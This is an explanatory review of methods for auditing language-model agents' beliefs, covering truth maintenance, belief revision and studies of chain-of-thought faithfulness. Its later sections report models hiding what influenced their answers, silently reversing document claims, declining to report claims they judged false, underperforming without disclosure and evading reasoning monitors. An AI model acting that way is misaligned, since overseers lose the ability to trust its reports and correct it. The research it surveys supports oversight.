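# Truth maintenance and belief revision as tools for auditing the reasoning of language-model agents

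## What truth maintenance, belief revision and an audit of beliefs are

Truth maintenance and belief revision both address what should happen to a system's other beliefs when one belief turns out to be wrong. A truth maintenance system is a program that records why another program believes each thing and takes a belief out of use when its recorded reasons no longer hold. Belief revision theory is a branch of logic that sets conditions on how a set of beliefs should change when new information conflicts with it. Computer scientists developed truth maintenance in the 1970s, and philosophers and logicians gave belief revision theory its standard form in 1985. Both groups were thinking of beliefs written out as separate sentences.

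Language-model agents face a messier form of the same problem. An agent that works on a task for a week writes itself notes, draws conclusions from them, and acts on those conclusions days later. If a note from the first day was false, some of the later work is probably unsound, and someone has to find out which parts. Auditing an agent's beliefs means establishing what it relies on and why, then checking that a correction works. Here, a "belief" is any statement that the agent stores or relies on when it acts, and the term implies nothing about inner experience.

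### Where an agent's beliefs sit

A language model on its own turns one text into another and retains nothing between calls. Engineers make an agent out of it by running it repeatedly towards a goal and letting it call tools such as a search engine or a file editor. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the loop as two equations, one for acting and one for remembering:

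a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r)

Here x is the input at the current step, M is the memory, and g is the agent's goals. The function R reads from memory whatever seems relevant to x, and the model π then picks an action a. U then updates the memory using the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. The new memory M′ is carried into the next step, so an auditor has to check more than the final answer. As Du observes, one bad write can corrupt the memory for many later steps.

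The memory *M* is stored in several places. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on storage design, uses the usual division into memory in the prompt, in external storage and in the model's weights.

The prompt, or context window, is the text the model can see at one moment: its instructions, recent messages, tool results and its own working. An auditor with a saved copy can read all of it. But windows are finite, and models recall their contents less accurately as they fill up, so long-running agents use what Anthropic calls compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and starts a fresh window from the summary. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps architectural decisions and unresolved bugs through this step and drops redundant tool outputs. This is sensible engineering, but it makes auditing harder because tool outputs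 are often the evidence for a decision, and the summary may keep the decision without that evidence. Du gives an invented but realistic example in which a user tells the agent on day one never to call the production database directly. The instruction survives the first round of summarising but is gone by the third.

A memory store holds the records that an agent keeps outside the model and reads back later. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a commercial one, a directory of text files that the agent reads and edits with ordinary file tools. It carries information between sessions, which would otherwise each start with a fresh context. Every change is saved as a new version that later edits do not overwrite, so developers can see who changed what and when, and they can correct a bad memory by hand. The service guarantees to keep older versions for only 30 days, though recent versions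 of memories still in use are exempt from this limit. Anthropic's announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, adds that the log identifies the agent and session a memory came from.

That already provides much of an audit trail, but the documentation does not describe any link from one memory to the others it depends on. Suppose one file records that a supplier is certified, and a second file, written a week later, recommends the supplier for that reason. The version history will date both files and trace each to its session, but correcting the first file will not change the recommendation in the second.

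Beliefs are hardest to audit in the weights, the numbers that training fixes inside the model. A model may treat a certain registry as authoritative, or expect small suppliers to ship late, without any file in which an auditor could look up, date or delete that belief. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread over stored memory, retrieved text, summaries and weights all at once, with only some of them stated as explicit propositions, and considers how to revise such scattered beliefs an open research problem. The classical methods apply most directly to the memory store and to any saved part of the context window.

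### The questions an auditor asks

Four questions make up the audit:

1. What does the agent believe?
2. On what grounds?
3. What falls if one of those grounds is false?
4. Did the correction take effect?

The questions in the middle of this list are old. In *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, an overview of both fields, Shapiro (1998) sets out what any belief revision system for a knowledge base should be able to do. It should find the assertions used to derive a given assertion, which answers question 2, and find everything derived from a given assumption, which answers question 3. It should also be able to make the correction by deleting an assertion together with whatever was derived from it.

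Questions 1 and 4 hardly arose for the programs Shapiro had in mind. Their beliefs were entries in a database, so a programmer could print the list, and a program that consulted the database could not keep using a deleted entry. An agent built on a language model, however, has some beliefs that are not in any list. It may also still act on the old version of a note after someone has corrected it, because the old version is also in a summary, an earlier plan or the weights.

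Reading the log from top to bottom is a poor way to find the answers, because a log gives only the sequence of events. An agent's action may depend on an observation from days before, a remembered conclusion or a message from another agent. Foster therefore argues that an auditor needs a partial order of causes, in which some events bear on others and many do not. Foster considers it an unsolved problem of agent engineering to record such dependencies in a form that people can audit.

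### The supplier example

A small case shows what such a web looks like. A company has an agent choose a supplier for a part and draft the order. The agent takes three beliefs from outside. Belief A comes from a registry lookup, which returned the supplier as certified. Belief B comes from an inspection report, which also lists the supplier as certified. Belief C comes from an email in which the supplier promises delivery by 1 March. The agent then reasons as follows:

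```
A  registry lookup: certified ------> eligible ---+

^        |
B  inspection report: certified ---------+        +--> choose this supplier --> order drafted

|
C  email: delivery by 1 March ------> on time ----+
```

A, B and C are assumptions: beliefs that the agent takes from an observation, a source or a default and does not derive from other beliefs. Everything to their right is derived. What connects them are justifications, where a justification is a record that certain beliefs together support another belief. There are five:

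- A supports "eligible".
- B supports "eligible".
- C supports "on time".
- "Eligible" and "on time" together support "choose this supplier".
- "Choose this supplier" supports "order drafted".

In the graph above, two lines meet at "eligible" and two meet at "choose this supplier", but "eligible" has two justifications, either of which is enough, while "choose this supplier" has a single justification with two members, both of which are needed. Ordinary prose blurs this difference. An agent might write that the supplier is certified according to the registry and the inspectors, can deliver by 1 March, and is therefore the right choice. That sentence fits the graph, but it fits equally well a company policy that requires both certificates, under which the failure of one would make the supplier ineligible. Unlike a list of the sources the agent consulted, a set of justifications shows whether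 one certificate is enough.

The last item in the chain, "order drafted", also differs a little from the rest because it is a belief about something the agent has done. The draft exists in the company's purchasing system regardless of what the agent later believes.

### How a truth maintenance system is built

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes the design's two parts as a problem solver, which draws inferences, and a truth maintenance system (TMS), which records those inferences as justifications. The problem solver, or reasoner, contains all the knowledge of the subject, such as what a certificate is and why one matters. The TMS stores only beliefs and the justifications between them.

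In the supplier case, the reasoner would read the registry result, conclude that the supplier is eligible, and send the record keeper the belief "eligible" with the justification "because of A". Later, after reading the inspection report, it would send a second justification for the same belief, "because of B", which the record keeper would store alongside the first. The record keeper updates its labels after each message. A belief is labelled *in* if the recorded justifications currently support it, and *out* if they do not. When support for a belief changes, the record keeper also checks the beliefs that depend on it and relabels them where necessary.

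A belief is *out* when the reasoner has no current reason to hold it, which does not make it false. De Kleer warns in a footnote against confusing lack of belief in a statement with belief in its negation. If "on time" is *out*, an agent has no current reason to expect delivery by 1 March. To expect the parts to be late, it would need a further belief, "late", with its own justification. When a reasoner withdraws a belief, making it *out*, it stops using the belief but keeps its record. If the support comes back, so does the belief, and the reasoner need not repeat the work that led to it.

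The auditor can answer two of their questions by following the arrows in this record. Tracing them backwards from "order drafted" leads to its grounds, and tracing them forwards from C leads to everything that C helps to support. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) already mentions that the stored justifications supply the basic material for explaining why a program believes something.

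Doyle's justifications were richer than those in the supplier graph, because a belief could rest on the absence of another belief as well as on beliefs the program held. For example, the agent might trust a promised delivery date as long as it holds no belief that the supplier has missed dates before. Its trust in the date is then a default, and the record shows what would overturn it. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. Doyle also allowed justification by conditional proof, which records that one belief follows from certain others, whether or not the program currently holds those others.

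Separating the reasoner from the record has a drawback. Shapiro writes that in such a system "there is no logical principle connecting an assertion to its justifications." The system stores whatever justifications the reasoner supplies. If the reasoner had claimed that the supplier was eligible because of the delivery email, the system would have stored that too, and would have withdrawn "eligible" if the email proved false and nothing else supported it. This was a minor concern in the 1970s, because the reasoner was a program that applied explicit rules, and the rule it had just applied was the justification. A language model generates its reasons as text, and experiments are needed to determine whether that text names what actually produced the conclusion.

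Researchers are now applying truth maintenance to language-model agents, and they have run into the problem of where to get the justifications. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, present their system as a truth maintenance system over memories in natural language. In their running example, an agent has used a claim supported by a stored memory in a hotel-booking decision. The agent then learns that Hotel X has sold out for 10 January. The system marks the old memory as superseded, flags the claim for checking and keeps the decision only as history. A similar-looking memory with no link to the old one stays active. This demonstrates the record keeping, but the links between memories came from the benchmark's human-designed annotation, so the system did not have to find them. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, another 2026 paper, addresses this by having a model extract the justifications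 from dialogue while seeing only a bounded part of the memory store.

### Where truth maintenance came from

The original motive for truth maintenance was efficiency. Shapiro gives the example of a program that has accepted a hundred assertions in order and finds that the next one produces a contradiction. The simple remedy, chronological backtracking, is to retract the hundredth assertion and try again, then the ninety-ninth, and so on. If the third assertion is at fault, the program first discards all the later ones unnecessarily. In 1977 Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman, who were working on the computer analysis of electronic circuits, published an alternative. Their program recorded what each result depended on, so it could trace a contradiction directly to the assertions that produced it.

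In the same year Doyle, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarised in one page a general system for recording justifications and updating beliefs. The full journal account, *A Truth Maintenance System*, followed in 1979, and later writers usually cite it as the start of the field.

De Kleer, at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, developed his version out of frustration with the existing ones. He worked on troubleshooting circuits, where the program starts by assuming that each component works. In a broken circuit at least one of these assumptions is false, so the program's predictions eventually contradict each other, and it needs to compare several incompatible diagnoses side by side. Doyle's labels allow only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer's system instead labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, computed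 from the justifications the reasoner supplies. It can then switch between diagnoses with very little work, and a contradiction need not affect unrelated beliefs.

### Belief revision and its three operations

A truth maintenance system is a mechanism for updating beliefs, while belief revision theory studies what the updated beliefs should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the subject grew out of two lines of research that met in the 1980s. One was computer science research on updating databases, including Doyle's systems, and the other was philosophical work, begun by Isaac Levi and William Harper in the 1970s, on how a rational person should change their mind. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson then came to the problem through changes in legal codes, where a legislature that repeals a provision has to make sure it does not still follow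 from the remaining ones. Peter Gärdenfors came to it through the logic of "if" sentences. Their joint 1985 paper, *On the logic of theory change*, gave the field its standard model, called AGM after their initials.

The model represents beliefs as a set K of sentences that is closed under logical consequence, meaning that K contains every sentence that follows from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K. Three operations can change such a set.

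*Expansion* adds a sentence p to K and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If p conflicts with K, the result is inconsistent.

*Contraction*, written K ÷ p, reduces K to a subset that does not contain p. Because K is closed under logical consequence, removing p alone has no effect if other sentences in K still imply it. Enough of those sentences must also be removed that the rest no longer imply p.

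*Revision*, written K * p, accepts p and gives up as much of K as consistency requires. Levi showed how to build it from the other two operations. First contract by the negation of p, which makes room, and then expand by p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of both traditions, adapts a textbook example to show why revision is difficult. You believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. You conclude that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then you learn that it is in Brazil. Expansion would leave you with a contradiction. To revise, you must first give up the conclusion, which means giving up at least one of the three original beliefs or the unstated premise that compatriots were born in the same country. Logic alone doesn't determine which to give up. The AGM theory narrows the choice with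 rationality postulates, conditions that any reasonable operation should meet, but these still leave many answers open.

Closure under consequence is an idealisation, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, and the closed set K is generally infinite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi defended it by arguing that K contains what a person is *committed* to believing, which is more than the person actually believes. An agent's directory of notes looks much more like what later theorists call a belief base, a finite list of sentences not closed under consequence. Almeida and Casals regard the theory of belief bases as mature enough for engineers to start implementing it.

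Shapiro calls "belief revision" and "truth maintenance" essentially equivalent terms, but describes two communities with little in common. Those who built truth maintenance systems wanted working programs. Given a contradiction, their systems could list the assumptions behind it, but had no settled way to choose which one to give up. One of them, SNeBR, showed the list to the user and let the user choose. The AGM theorists had advice on how to choose, which was to lose as little information as possible and give up the least important beliefs first. However, they addressed it to ideal reasoners with infinite belief sets and did not concern themselves with implementation. The two groups also disagree over whether a rational believer needs to keep track of the reasons for its beliefs. Shapiro found that almost no publication in either tradition cited the other, which he thought was the most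 amazing fact about them. Two sets of postulates that logicians proposed in the 1990s even amounted to chronological backtracking, the procedure that truth maintenance was first developed to replace.

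## Judging what the agent's written reasoning can show

Suppose the agent in the supplier example has drafted its order and the supplier turns out not to be certified. The easiest way to find out why the agent chose it is to read the chain of thought (CoT), the text the model wrote before it acted. Many researchers treat that text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model, and that the share is 38% in medical AI.

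The agent's written reasoning explains its decision only if it is faithful, meaning that the reasons it states are the ones that produced the conclusion. This isn't guaranteed, because a language model generates its answer from the prompt and the reasoning together, so something in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The auditor may not have the full text either. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what vendors offer, Anthropic can return the raw reasoning, while OpenAI returns only summaries. Google shows the reasoning in its console but gives programs only a cryptographic signature.

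Researchers test for faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt, by tampering with the reasoning, or by looking inside the model.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added features to prompts that pushed the model towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The answers shifted, but the added features did not appear in the written reasoning as a cause. According to the online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, if the prompt affected the answer only through the written reasoning, then prompts that produce much the same reasoning should produce the same answer. The answers differed, so some of the prompt's influence must have bypassed the text.

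Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this into a standard test for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more, but its reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

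Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered a question without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the answer moved to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence and had another language model judge whether the reasoning openly relied on it. Across 10,276 such cases, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted them.

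These rates depend heavily on who does the judging. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found disclosure in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to review the cases without a keyword raised the figure to 82.6%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case by itself, put it at 69.7%. The gap was much wider for some hints than for others:

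| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the question gives this option as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% |
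| Unethical | Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. For the professor hint, the keyword-and-panel method passed 883 cases that Sonnet failed, while Sonnet passed only two that the method failed. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, so the choice of classifier changes which model looks best. Young had no human labels, so none of these numbers can be taken as the true rate. An auditor faces the same ambiguity when an agent writes "the registry lists the supplier as certified". The sentence shows that the agent read the registry, but the agent may have based its choice on something else.

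The consistency row is the most worrying for agents with a memory store. A line telling the model what it concluded last time is much like what an agent reads in its own notes. By the stricter count, the model disclosed that line's influence in its reasoning only about a third of the time.

Notes and messages are probably worse evidence than the reasoning itself. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Across 10,506 cases where the model had followed the hint, such words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% and in neither place in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with hint words in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. The keyword lists include ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", so some matches may not be real disclosures. Still,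 an agent that saves its conclusions but discards its thinking probably loses much of what an auditor needs.

A failed hint test is good evidence of an omission if the hint changed the answer. An Anthropic evaluation gave models hints to the right answer on questions they had previously got wrong. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet such questions again without a hint, and it got 16 of 52 right (METR, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). Some of the apparent concealment in that design was therefore luck. Young's hints point to wrong answers, which makes a lucky match less likely.

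Passing the test proves less, because it shows only that the reasoning disclosed an influence the experimenter had planted and knew to look for. Someone auditing a real transcript has no list of influences to check it against.

### Deleting or corrupting steps

Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, tampered with the reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If it did not, the model had not needed that part of the text. How much the answer depended on the text varied greatly between tasks and also varied with model size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts their finding that, within one family, a model with 13 billion parameters scored as more faithful than both smaller and larger ones.

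Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a finer version to 16 models. They removed one sentence at a time and called the share of removals that changed the answer *necessity*. They then supplied each sentence alone and called the share that recovered the answer *sufficiency*. Their score combines the two:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

When judging whether film reviews were positive, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, for a score of 0.87. GPT-5.4 scored close to zero on the same task, since removing a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer only 0.1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

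"Decorative" is too strong a word for an auditor's purposes. In the supplier example, the inspection report would still support "eligible" if the sentence about the registry were deleted. A perfectly faithful account of two independently sufficient reasons would therefore score zero necessity on both. One of Basu and Chakraborty's own experiments is consistent with this reading. When they wrote reviews whose sentences gave conflicting cues, necessity for three of the "decorative" models rose to between 28% and 35%.

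They also describe a middle category, "scaffolding", in which reasoning raises accuracy although no particular step matters. Their main example is Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, which solved 96% of a set of mathematics problems with reasoning and 2% without. But without reasoning it also scored 3% on film reviews, where random guessing would score about 50%. They tried several answer formats to rule out a formatting problem, but a score so far below chance still suggests that something other than missing reasoning went wrong.

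*Position* (2026) describes a test that an auditor could more easily adopt. The tester changes the factor given as decisive in the chain of thought, then runs the model again with the altered prompt. If the agent wrote that it chose a supplier for its 1 March delivery date, the auditor can change the date to 1 June and see whether the agent still chooses that supplier. If it does, either the stated reason was not the real one or the agent had another sufficient reason.

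None of this checks the connections between steps. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, attempt that by drawing a graph of the reasoning. For each step Aᵢ they identify a smallest set of earlier steps, σ(Aᵢ), from which it follows given the question q. They then estimate how much the model's prediction of Aᵢ depends on earlier steps *outside* that set:

D₁ = Σᵢ I(Aᵢ ; earlier steps not in σ(Aᵢ) | q, σ(Aᵢ))

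The sum includes the final answer as a last step. I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If D is the model's total dependence on earlier steps, the ratio D₁/D is the share that the written logic does not account for. Liu and colleagues found that the model tended to be less certain when this undisclosed share was high for the answer. The share had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was right, so an auditor cannot treat a correct answer as a sign of honest reasoning.

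The set σ(Aᵢ) closely resembles a justification in a truth maintenance system, but the method keeps only one set per step. If the method recorded the registry as the support for "eligible", it would count any further reliance on the inspection report as undisclosed, even if the text had mentioned both. It would need to allow alternative justifications to represent the supplier case correctly.

No general standard is available for choosing among these metrics. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have built tasks for which they know the faithful answer, but that this ground truth is specific to each task. It also notes that training a model to do better on one metric may not improve it on another.

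### Comparing the text with the model's activations

A more direct approach is to look at the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning. At the same points, they also forced the model to answer immediately and asked a second model to judge from the text so far whether the first had settled on an answer.

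On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before a reader of the text could, and the text continued as if the question were still open. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the reader improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these rates. For DeepSeek-R1, it nearly disappeared, falling from 0.417 on the easier questions to 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by only about half, from 0.435 to 0.227.

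Passages where the reasoning changes direction appeared almost exclusively in responses where their probes also showed large shifts, so a visible change of mind usually indicates real uncertainty somewhere in that response.

Only someone with access to the model's internals can run this test, which for most commercial models means the developer. The probes were also limited to four fixed options, while an agent deciding what to do next has no such list. And they show when an answer settled, but not why. If the supplier choice was fixed before the agent wrote about delivery dates, the auditor can rule out that passage as the cause but still does not know the actual cause.

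### When the model quietly changes the task

The tests so far assume that the model did what the user asked, and they examine its reasons. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that models sometimes replace the task with a different one without saying so. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. One version agreed with what models hold to be true and the other contradicted it. The models had to summarise the document, so an accurate summary would report the claim either way.

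Every aligned model tested was less accurate on the contradicting version, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported the contradicting claim accurately in 66.7% of cases. On safety-related documents, Claude mostly refused, which is easy to notice. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed the document's claim without warning 46.9% of the time after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, compared with 6.2% before that training.

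Asking for reasoning first made some large models perform worse, and Llama-3.1-70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. In GPT-4o's typical failure, the reasoning covered structure and style but never whether the claim was true, so it contained no trace of the failure. Claude more often reasoned that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it. Zahraei and colleagues consider this especially dangerous because the text looks responsible, but an auditor who knows the task can at least see the argument and object to it.

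Agents often summarise sources into notes, and a note that reverses its source's meaning becomes a false assumption attributed to a credible source. The safest check is to compare the note with the original document. Notes on a supplier's certificate are probably low-risk, since the gap was near zero on topics where the models had no firm prior view. In November 2026 OpenAI reported a related problem, in which a model did worse work on some tasks without disclosing this.

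### When the task is too hard to do without the text

METR argues that people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the hint tests. A hint like "the professor says A" is so simple that the model can use it without writing anything down. Planning sabotage is much harder, and a model would probably need to write out its reasoning to do it. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well a reader can predict some property of the model's behavior from its written reasoning, even if that reasoning omits things.

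To test this, METR used difficult mathematics problems with integer answers, which are hard to guess, and wrote 131 clues of varying complexity. Some clues contained a calculation or puzzle that a model could not solve without a chain of thought. In 21,272 runs with these clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly showed neither the working nor the use of a clue. A second model, which read the reasoning but not the clue, detected clue use 99.3% of the time and correctly found none in 96.2% of the runs that had no clue. Gray Swan's expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make models hide what they were doing, but produced no runs that escaped the detector.

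These are strong results for monitoring, but they help less with an audit of grounds. Under METR's relaxed definition, reasoning was faithful if it showed every major step of working out the clue, even if it gave a false source for the clue. In one of METR's examples, the text attributes the clue's calculation to a dream. An auditor could tell from this that something odd had happened, but not which source to correct. Under the stricter definition, which requires the text to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also notes that it told the models to use the clues, and that its clue and no-clue runs used different kinds of prompt, which may have made detection easier.

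Emmons and colleagues (2025) made the more general argument that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested that claim with medical diagnosis. They ran Qwen3-8B many times on each case, with and without one fact about the patient, and compared how often it gave the right diagnosis:

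R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the success rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without, R is 0.2, so the fact influenced at least a fifth of the right answers. A faithful model should mention the fact in at least that share of its right answers. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases where the chance of a right answer without it was below 1%.

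On a thyroid dataset, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the model almost never mentioned this in its written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the influence entered after the reasoning by inserting the patient's sex only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence had passed through the written reasoning.

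The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. METR's complex clues took several steps of work on the clue itself, while a patient's sex can tilt many steps slightly without any step being about it. Bürger and colleagues suspect that a factor can be monitored through the text when it needs enough consecutive processing of its own. METR concedes that simple influences, such as a job applicant's membership of a protected group, may not appear in the text. The supplier agent's written reasoning will probably show a long delivery-date calculation, but it could easily omit a mild preference for a familiar company name.

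### The frontier models of autumn 2026

The argument from difficulty gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is the clearest recent evidence. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* explains that the evaluations measure how much incriminating information the reasoning contains when the model misbehaves, both in ordinary conditions and when testers encourage it to evade monitoring.

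Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its own chain of thought, up from 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that repeats computation inside the model and leaves traces that are harder to read.

In its safety overview, OpenAI says the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that told it to do so, and that it has seen no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. It thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. However, according to the system card's change log, an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

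An auditor should not assume that last year's disclosure rate applies to this year's model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways in which training can make reasoning less readable, including penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose indicators of whether the conditions for monitoring still hold. Auditors could then at least judge how much weight to give the written reasoning.

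### What an auditor can infer from a transcript

An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of what influenced the agent than of what didn't. If the agent writes that it relied on an unverified email, the auditor has a good lead and can test it by changing the email and running the agent again. If the agent doesn't mention the email, that is only weak evidence that the email had no influence, especially if it could have swayed the choice without much thought. If the decision needed a long calculation and the written reasoning contains one, the auditor can reasonably believe that the agent used it.

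Even these judgements come from averages over many runs. Bürger and colleagues stress that their experiments cannot show whether a fact influenced any individual response. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that, for an agent, the link from reasoning to action also needs checking.

Even if the written reasoning is completely faithful, it shows the auditor only the grounds for one decision and some of what the agent believed at the time. It leaves out beliefs that played no part in that decision. A transcript from before a correction also cannot show whether the correction took effect.

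Written reasoning is least able to answer the audit's third question, which conclusions lose their support if one of the grounds is false. An auditor can learn from the supplier transcript that the choice rested on the registry lookup, but not what else did. The agent may have used the same lookup to approve an invoice or to shortlist the supplier for another part, and the auditor would have to read every later transcript to find out. Searching for the word "registry" would catch only some of these cases, because a later session may have begun from a note that just said "eligible supplier". That session's reasoning could be entirely faithful without mentioning the registry.

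## Testing whether the agent keeps its beliefs consistent and up to date

A transcript shows how an agent reasoned on one occasion. To learn how it handles a correction, an auditor can change a fact the agent relies on, let it continue working, and check what else changes. It makes sense to do this before adding any record keeping, because the results show which failures the record keeping would have to fix.

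Suppose the supplier writes again to move delivery from 1 March to 1 April. The agent could go wrong in four ways:

- *Self-contradiction:* it gives 1 March in one answer and 1 April in another, although nothing new arrived in between.
- *Missed update:* it goes on giving 1 March.
- *Missed consequence:* it gives 1 April but still lists the supplier as on time.
- *Old action:* it says the supplier will be late and sends the order anyway.

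An overall accuracy score combines missed updates, missed consequences and actions that ignore what the agent knows, although these failures need different repairs. Better search of the memory store might fix a missed update, while fixing a missed consequence requires a record of what depended on the delivery date. If the agent knows that the supplier will be late and orders anyway, neither repair will help, and someone has to check its actions.

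### Self-contradiction

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the game of Twenty Questions to look for contradictions. The model secretly picks an item from a list and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Two of its answers are inconsistent if they cannot both be true (aᵢ ∧ aⱼ ⊨ ⊥), whatever the right answers were. By this definition, an agent that always places a supplier in the same wrong city is consistent. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues argue for separating consistency from accuracy in this way, because questions with known answers also test how well the model can solve them.

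A different answer on a second run is not always a contradiction either. If two suppliers are equally good, a sensible agent might choose either. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tried to exclude such cases by writing 175 short questions with high stakes or a clear best answer. They put each question to a model 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into incompatible positions. With pₖ as the share of answers in position k, they measured the spread as

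H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

which is zero when all the answers are compatible. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, equivalent to about 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow sets of examples did worse, by between 0.10 and 0.85. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself.

An agent built on a standard frontier model will therefore probably pass a simple repeat test, but a company that has fine-tuned its own model should run one. Graham and colleagues designed their measure to catch only glaring incoherence, so they do not claim to have proved frontier models coherent. They also asked isolated questions, so their models had no stored notes that could conflict.

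### Missed updates

Early tests of updating used short logic puzzles. *Belief Revision* (2024) introduced Belief-R, a dataset in which new information sometimes overturns an earlier conclusion and sometimes doesn't. Models that were good at updating often did worse when no update was needed, so a test in which every case required an update would have overstated their ability. *ReviseQA*, by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, moved the puzzles into conversations, adding or removing facts and rules at every turn. The models tested often failed to stay logically consistent as the facts changed.

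*AGM-Bench* reports a similar imbalance in seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They usually accepted the new information but also dropped beliefs it did not affect. After several revisions in a row, they also kept using retracted beliefs.

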